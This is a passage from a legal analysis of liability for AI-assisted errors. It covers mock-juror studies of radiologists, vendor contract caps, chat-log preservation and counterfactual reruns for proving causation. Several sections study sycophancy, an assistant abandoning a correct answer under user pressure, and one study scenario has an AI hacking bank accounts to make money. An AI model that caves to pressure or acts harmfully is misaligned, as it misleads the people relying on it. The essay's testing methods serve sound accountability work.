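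These sanctions protect the courts but seldom compensate anyone, and they can harm the lawyer's own client. Ars Technica's *Lawyer sets new standard for abuse of AI; judge tosses case* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York, Katherine Polk Failla, ended a case because a lawyer kept answering requests for corrections with more fake citations. A client who loses a good case this way can sue the lawyer for negligence but would have to prove what the case was worth.

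### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few medical claims involving AI have reached a verdict, so researchers have tested how ordinary people might decide them. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants read about radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality and decided whether each was liable. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rates. These are the results for the brain bleed.

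| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clear results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

An AI that agreed with the radiologist gave little protection unless jurors knew its error rate, while one that disagreed badly hurt the radiologist's defense. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to keep disagreement off the record, and the easiest way to do that is to ask the AI a leading question. This is bad for patients, who need the disagreement most, and it would also hurt the doctor's defense if the jury saw the prompt.

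A follow-up by the same research group suggests a better precaution. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who rejected a correct AI warning of a bleed. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Jurors seem to give credit for an independent look. A doctor using a chatbot could similarly write down a diagnosis first, then give the chatbot the findings without that diagnosis.

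Jurors do not always see following the AI as the safer choice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Each read one version of a case in which a cancer patient came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. When the AI advised the standard dose, Americans rated accepting it as more reasonable than rejecting it (5.45 against 4.74 on a seven-point scale), as did German doctors (6.03 against 5.31). When the AI advised a non-standard dose, all three groups judged acceptance and rejection about equally. The answers date from 2023 and 2024, and opinions of AI may have changed since.

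None of these medical experiments varied how the doctor put the question. Neither did *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a November 2026 study of AI in legal decisions, which varied the AI's role and the human's authority but never had the human ask for a particular answer. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) provides the nearest evidence. In its first experiment, 50 people read about a user who told an AI to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. They gave the AI an average blame score of 78 and the user 45. That user had named a harmless goal and left the method to the AI, whereas the doctor supplied the wrong conclusion. Jurors might well be harsher on the doctor, but nobody has tested this.

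Jurors who blame an AI must reassign its share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to divide fault in invented cases, such as a voice-cloning scam and a loss of business data. About 36% gave the AI a share. The researchers then explained that an AI cannot legally bear fault and asked for a new division. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or the user, although all of it could have gone to the company that deployed the AI.

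Part of that shift is arithmetic, because removing one party raises everyone else's percentage. Even after allowing for this, victims or users received extra blame in 26 of 95 judgments. One participant first gave 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the company's share fell to 30%, while the user's rose to 45% and the victim's to 25%. A doctor is in the user's position, so a hospital that asks a jury to blame the vendor risks the jury blaming the doctor instead.

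### Getting money back from the vendor

If the hospital pays the man with the brain bleed $200,000 and wants to recover it from the vendor, it should start with the contract. A warranty is a promise about the product, such as a minimum accuracy, and the hospital can sue for breach of it without proving that the vendor was careless. An indemnity is a promise to reimburse specified losses. If the contract has neither, an English hospital can bring a contribution claim under the 1978 Act, but it must show that the vendor was also liable to the patient.

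That is easier for a hospital than for a solicitor whose client has lost only money, because the patient's injury is physical. The hospital would still usually have to prove negligence. Mills & Reeve reports the UKJT's view that most AI tools used by professionals fall outside Britain's strict product liability law, which covers tangible goods. Clyde & Co thinks a scanner with built-in AI might be covered.

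The vendor will blame the doctor's prompt, and it can support that defense if the system mentions the bleed when rerun with a neutral question. It can also rely on any contract term that excludes claims arising from use against its instructions. In the United States, it could try to extend to AI the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a drug manufacturer generally meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient.

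The hospital's best reply is that the vendor built the tool for doctors. Doctors think in provisional diagnoses and write them into the records the tool reads, so a tool that a provisional diagnosis can steer is unfit for its market. But the hospital chose the tool and trained its staff, and a judge could fairly ask why it didn't teach them to leave the diagnosis out.

If the court finds the vendor 25% responsible, the vendor's share of the $200,000 is $50,000. But the contract caps its liability to the hospital at $20,000, so it pays only that amount and the hospital bears the other $180,000. The 1978 Act does not override the cap, because it leaves in place express contract terms that regulate contribution.

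With this cap, the argument about the prompt saves the vendor money only if it brings the vendor's share below 10% or shows that the vendor was not liable at all. Reducing the share from 25% to 15% saves nothing, since 15% is still $30,000, which is above the cap. The hospital has the greater interest in attacking the cap. It could argue that the cap is unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act, though that would be hard if its own lawyers negotiated the figure. The Act's ban on limiting liability for negligent injury probably won't help either. In Thompson v T Lohan (1987), the Court of Appeal held that the ban protects the victim and does not stop two businesses from agreeing which of them finally pays.

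The result changes if the patient sues the vendor. He never agreed to the cap, so where each defendant is liable for the whole loss, he can collect all $200,000 from the vendor. The vendor can then recover the hospital's 75% share, or $150,000, and bears the remaining $50,000 unless the contract requires the hospital to cover that too.

The hospital's insurer pays whatever the hospital cannot recover, if the policy covers it. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI" policies, which neither clearly cover nor clearly exclude losses from AI-assisted decisions. That gap is a bigger risk for a solicitor or valuer in a small practice than for a hospital, because $180,000 could be more than the practice is worth.

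## Can a court measure what the user's wording contributed?

A provider that blames the tenant's wording has to show that different wording would have produced a different answer. An expert can test this with a counterfactual rerun, which means giving the AI system the same facts a thousand times and changing only how the user asks. Nobody could do this with a human solicitor, who would remember the first meeting. The reruns can be good evidence of how steering affected the answer, provided that someone has kept the conversation and the system that produced it.

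### What the expert needs

The transcript is only part of the record. With each message the tenant sends, the model also receives the deployer's system prompt, anything the assistant has stored from earlier chats, and any documents it has looked up. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) point out in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* that this combined input usually disappears after the request unless the operator logs it. The expert also needs the settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is.

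| Evidence | Who usually holds it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | The tenant and the website | What she typed, and when the answer changed |
| System prompt and settings | The website | Whether the website did some of the steering |
| Stored memory and retrieved documents | Whoever runs the assistant | What else could have shaped the answer |
| Exact model version | The website or the developer | Which system to rerun |
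| Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training data, test results | The developer | Why the system gives way, and whether anyone knew |

With a general assistant, the developer holds everything listed in the table. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that the evidence that best explains a failure is often the hardest for the injured party to obtain. Nobody has yet evaluated their proposed framework on a body of real investigations.

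Leaving anything out of a rerun changes the experiment. If the website told its assistant to be encouraging about tenants' rights, a rerun without that instruction tests a different product. The problem is worse with long chat histories, since rerunning one question from Bowen Wan's chats would leave out most of what ChatGPT may have been responding to.

### Getting hold of the records

The newspapers' copyright litigation against OpenAI has produced the best-known rulings on chat logs. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. In June Judge Sidney Stein refused to reconsider the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That October Wang lifted the requirement for logs from after 26 September, with a few exceptions, as CCStartup's *Judge lifts order requiring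 OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs* (2025) reports. In January 2026 Stein upheld a separate order to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that OpenAI had wanted to produce only those involving the plaintiffs' works.

Providers routinely delete logs, so the tenant should ask the provider to preserve hers as soon as the landlord rejects her notice. She might also want to know how the assistant responded to other tenants who pressed it. Stein's ruling is a useful precedent for demanding a whole sample rather than the provider's selection.

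Judges have also ruled on individual users' chats. In April 2026 Judge Harold Kahn in San Francisco ordered OpenAI to give a woman's lawyers the logs of an ex-boyfriend she accused of stalking her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In June a New York judge, Rhonda Fischer, blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal research for a lawsuit, which American law protects as work product (The Law Reporters, *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records*, 2026). The tenant probably could not use that protection to withhold the unfavorable parts of her conversation, because she was deciding whether to leave a shop, not preparing a case. She can also hardly sue over the assistant's last answer while withholding the messages that led to it.

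A rule requiring providers to keep all chat logs would help claimants, but it would also put users' privacy at risk, and most of those users would never sue anyone. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) warns that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised logs.

### When the provider has withdrawn the model

English claimants usually have six years to sue in negligence, but commercial models do not last nearly as long. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, report 22 retirements at three providers, with a median life of 16.4 months. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but it does not require anyone to keep the model running.

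Rerunning the conversation on a newer model is a poor substitute for using the original. Ku and Siddiqui compared how Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B decided whether to approve or refuse the same 50 cases. The company hosting the Llama model recommended GPT-OSS as its replacement. The models disagreed in 19 cases (38%), and approvals fell from 23 with Llama to 6 with GPT-OSS. Different settings may explain some of this. Still, a stricter replacement could make the tenant's pressure look harmless, so a provider might want to offer the rerun as evidence.

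A model can also change while its name stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) notes that no rule requires providers to announce such changes. According to *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026), regulators dealing with xAI's chatbot Grok in late 2025 had no definitive way to distinguish the version that produced harmful output from the version deployed as a fix. Published research often won't help identify the version either. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) found that only 14% of references to major providers' models in the papers it surveyed identified an exact version.

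A company can keep a model after withdrawing it from use. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. *Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that companies could regularly publish a short mathematical proof that they still hold an archived file, without revealing its contents. An outside auditor would first have to confirm that the file was the real model. A judge could then order the company to run the old model for an expert, similar to the secure access that *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends for investigators.

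### Kahana's preference test

Eran Kahana's commentary for Stanford Law School describes a test that shows whether a system bends toward the conclusion a user wants. Applied to the lease, it would run as follows:

1. The expert gives the system the lease and the arrears, with a neutral task: assess whether the clause lets the tenant leave.
2. The expert repeats this with the same facts and the same task, adding only a hint that she hopes the answer is yes.
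3. The expert compares the two conclusions, and also the confidence, the authorities cited, the treatment of law that goes against her, and the recommended action. A refusal counts as an answer.
4. The expert changes a fact that should matter, for example by stating that she has paid all the arrears, and checks that the answer changes.
5. The expert repeats everything over many runs, and then over whole conversations.

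The fourth step detects a system that answers no to everybody. Such a system would pass the comparison in the third step but be useless to a tenant who had paid.

Kahana thinks the test can locate and prove sycophancy, but it is designed to expose a tendency in a product, and a court also has to decide what happened in one conversation. In variant C the expert should therefore start from the actual log, keep everything up to the correct first answer, and replace the tenant's objection with a neutral message such as "Is there anything else I should know about this clause?" *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) shows how tightly researchers can control such a comparison. They rebuilt an archived conversation exactly, continued it three times with the same random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices), and varied only one code in the information a tool returned. An outside expert testing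 a commercial assistant can rarely control that much.

The two sides will also argue about what counts as neutral wording. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes that everyone at a meeting disliked their idea. In the neutral version, people were "quiet" afterward. This removes the user's slant, but if the user had heard complaints, it arguably removes a fact as well. *SWAYed by False Premises* avoids the problem by comparing opposite stances, which here would mean a tenant hoping to leave and a tenant hoping to stay. But this measures the full difference between the assessments the two tenants would get, while the court wants to know how stating one hope changed the assessment compared with stating none.

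### One logged answer is one draw

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) put 500 questions based on real disputes to leading models of the time, with the temperature set to zero to minimise randomness. Even when the wording was identical, the models sometimes favoured one party and sometimes the other.

The wrong answer in the tenant's log is therefore only one of the answers the system could have given, and repeating the question once or twice proves very little. In Walters v. OpenAI, two people retyped the messages that had produced the false story, and neither got it again. If ChatGPT produced that story one time in five, two attempts would both fail to reproduce it 64% of the time.

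The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. With 100 runs of each wording, an expert could easily tell an error rate of 12% from one of 60%, but not 10% from 15%, because chance alone often produces a gap of five points. About 1,000 runs of each would be enough to detect the smaller difference.

A recording of an AI's answers is good evidence of what happened, but it doesn't show how the AI would have answered a different message. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents that can play back stored answers. The paper treats rerunning a prompt on a hosted model a month later as a new experiment.

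### An invented example

Suppose an expert runs variant C thousands of times in four combinations of wording and system. The loaded wording is the tenant's objection, and the neutral wording replaces it with a neutral message. The agreeable system is the one she used, and the robust system is the one a careful provider would have offered. The table shows how often the final answer is wrong.

| | Neutral wording | Loaded wording |
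|---|---|---|
| Robust system | 10% | 15% |
| Agreeable system | 12% | 60% |

The tenant used loaded wording on the agreeable system, which gave her a 60% risk of error. Neutral wording would have cut this to 12%, removing 80% of the errors, and a robust design would have cut it to 15%, removing 75%. The provider could argue that her wording caused 80% of the problem, and she could argue that the system's design caused 75%. Both would be using the figures correctly, but the percentages add up to 155%, so they cannot both be shares of the blame.

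The two sides' estimates overlap because most of the errors need both causes. The loaded wording alone adds 5 percentage points to the 10% baseline error rate, and the agreeable design alone adds 2, but together they add 50. The other 43 points appear only when both causes are present. Removing either cause eliminates them, so each side counts all 43.

The overlap is not a problem under the but-for test, the ordinary rule on causation. The claimant must show on the balance of probabilities that the breach made the difference, meaning that it more likely than not did. On these figures, at least 75% of the wrong answers would have been right on a robust system, so the provider's breach meets the test. Her wording also meets it, at 80%, but this does not rule out the breach as a cause, because a loss can have more than one but-for cause. If the robust system had gone wrong 35% of the time under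 the same pressure, the guaranteed minimum of 75% would drop to 42%, and the experiment would no longer prove causation by itself.

### Splitting the overlap

To get a single division of the effect between the two causes, a court could use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a joint gain among the players of a game. An expert would start with neither cause present, add them one at a time in each possible order, and average each cause's contribution across the orders.

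| Order | Added by wording | Added by design |
|---|---|---|
| Wording first | 15 − 10 = 5 points | 60 − 15 = 45 points |
| Design first | 60 − 12 = 48 points | 12 − 10 = 2 points |
| Average | 26.5 points | 23.5 points |

The averages add up to the 50-point excess, with wording accounting for 53% and design for 47%. These shares depend on giving both orders equal weight, a convention that no fact about the case requires. They also depend on which causes the expert includes. If the expert added the website's encouraging system prompt as a third cause, the other two shares would usually change.

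Researchers already use the method on the parts of a single prompt. *llmSHAP* (2025) examines how the method behaves when the system's answers vary randomly. If the expert stores one answer for each combination of parts, the shares add up exactly, but the system looks more consistent than it is. Averaging many answers makes the estimates steadier, but the shares may no longer add up exactly. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the effect of each part. Either technique could help separate the effect of the tenant's hope from that of her description of the clause.

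A jury should not simply use 53% as the tenant's share of the fault. In any state with a 50% or 51% bar, that would prevent her from recovering anything. Variant B could produce the same table, with "I'm hoping for a yes" as the loaded wording, although she was not at fault there. The calculation counts a hopeful remark and a badly trained assistant as the same kind of input, regardless of fault.

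The 48 points are also a misleading measure of her influence. The same words add only 5 points on the robust system, so the larger figure mostly reflects how badly the agreeable system handles ordinary pressure. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly distinguishes the model's contribution, which is to readily accommodate the user's conclusion, from the user's responsibility for framing a task deceptively or presenting unchecked output as authoritative. The averages may help a court weigh causal strength, but the court has to judge carelessness separately.

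### Who has to prove what

The claimant must prove causation, while the defendant must prove that the claimant was careless and that her carelessness contributed to the loss. Each side therefore needs a different comparison from the expert's first table. The tenant needs to compare the two systems under loaded wording, where the error rate is 60% on the agreeable system and 15% on the other. The provider needs to compare the agreeable system's error rates with and without loaded wording, which are 60% and 12%. According to A&O Shearman, the UKJT thinks that simulations comparing different inputs or guardrails could help to prove causation, which covers both comparisons.

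The tenant's experiment is harder to run because it needs a robust system, which may not exist. One candidate, as in a design-defect claim, is the same model with extended reasoning switched on. The provider already has the system it needs and only has to change a sentence.

A missing record can count against the party that should have kept it. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, describes the English principle of "claimant benevolence", which comes from Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet (2010), a hearing-loss claim in which the employer had not measured the noise. Where a defendant's breach of duty has made something hard to prove, the judge takes a generous view of the claimant's evidence and a critical view of the defendant's. The UKJT thinks the principle could apply to an application developer that ought to have recorded certain inputs and did not. It does not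 reverse the burden of proof, and a provider that deleted the tenant's chat under a sensible privacy policy may have breached no duty. American federal judges are stricter about lost electronic records, and can tell a jury to assume that the records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them.

### Does material contribution help her?

English law sometimes relaxes the but-for test when several causes combine. In a UKJT example relayed by Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, negligently discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution past a threshold. Each plant can be liable because it materially contributed to the damage. Mandagere notes that the UKJT's version of this principle applies only when there are several wrongdoers, such as a developer and a website whose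 mistakes combined.

The exception is a poor fit for a case with one careless provider and one careless tenant. On the figures above, the tenant doesn't need it, because the provider's breach passes the but-for test. She would need it only if a carefully built assistant would probably have given in to her too, in which case the provider's carelessness probably made no difference. The usual reason for the exception would also be missing. It stops two wrongdoers from both escaping liability by blaming each other, but nobody could sue the tenant for her own loss.

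She can argue from the leading case, Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw (1956), in which a steelworker became ill after breathing silica dust from two sources in one workshop. His employer was to blame for only one source, but was liable because the dust it should have removed had materially contributed to the disease. Crown Office Chambers' *The material contribution test and indivisible injury* (2023) explains that in Holmes v Poeton (2023) the Court of Appeal applied the rule to injuries that cannot be divided into parts, though only as a partial exception to the but-for test.

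But the dust the employer was at fault for had entered the worker's lungs and helped make him ill. The reruns would show only that a careless design made a wrong answer more likely. In a 2026 case about Covid deaths in care homes, the High Court refused to treat a raised risk of infection as a contribution to the infection itself, according to CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*. The Court of Appeal had already stressed the narrow limits of material contribution, according to LexisNexis' *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025). Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), an asbestos case, does allow liability for raising a risk, but A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied it outside personal injury. A tenant who has lost only money should therefore plan to win on the but-for test.

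### Would a judge admit a rerun?

No reported decision appears to have admitted or refused a controlled rerun of a chatbot conversation to show how the user's wording affected the output. The UKJT expects experts to fill gaps in this way and, according to Mills & Reeve, suggests that they review the prompts and generate different scenarios to test how the AI arrived at its output. In an American federal court, the judge would first have to find the expert's method reliable. An expert would have a reasonable chance of meeting that requirement by identifying the exact model version, running each wording often enough and reporting every result, but not by typing the question into whichever model was available.

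Selective testing is a greater danger than bad statistics. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), a copyright case, a federal judge in California treated the prompts the plaintiffs' lawyers had used to test ChatGPT as protected work product, except the ones that produced the results in their complaint. If other judges agree, either side in the tenant's case could try hundreds of wordings in private and show the court only the ones that helped. English judges can reduce this danger by appointing a single joint expert, who could agree the wordings with both sides and fix the number of runs before seeing any results.
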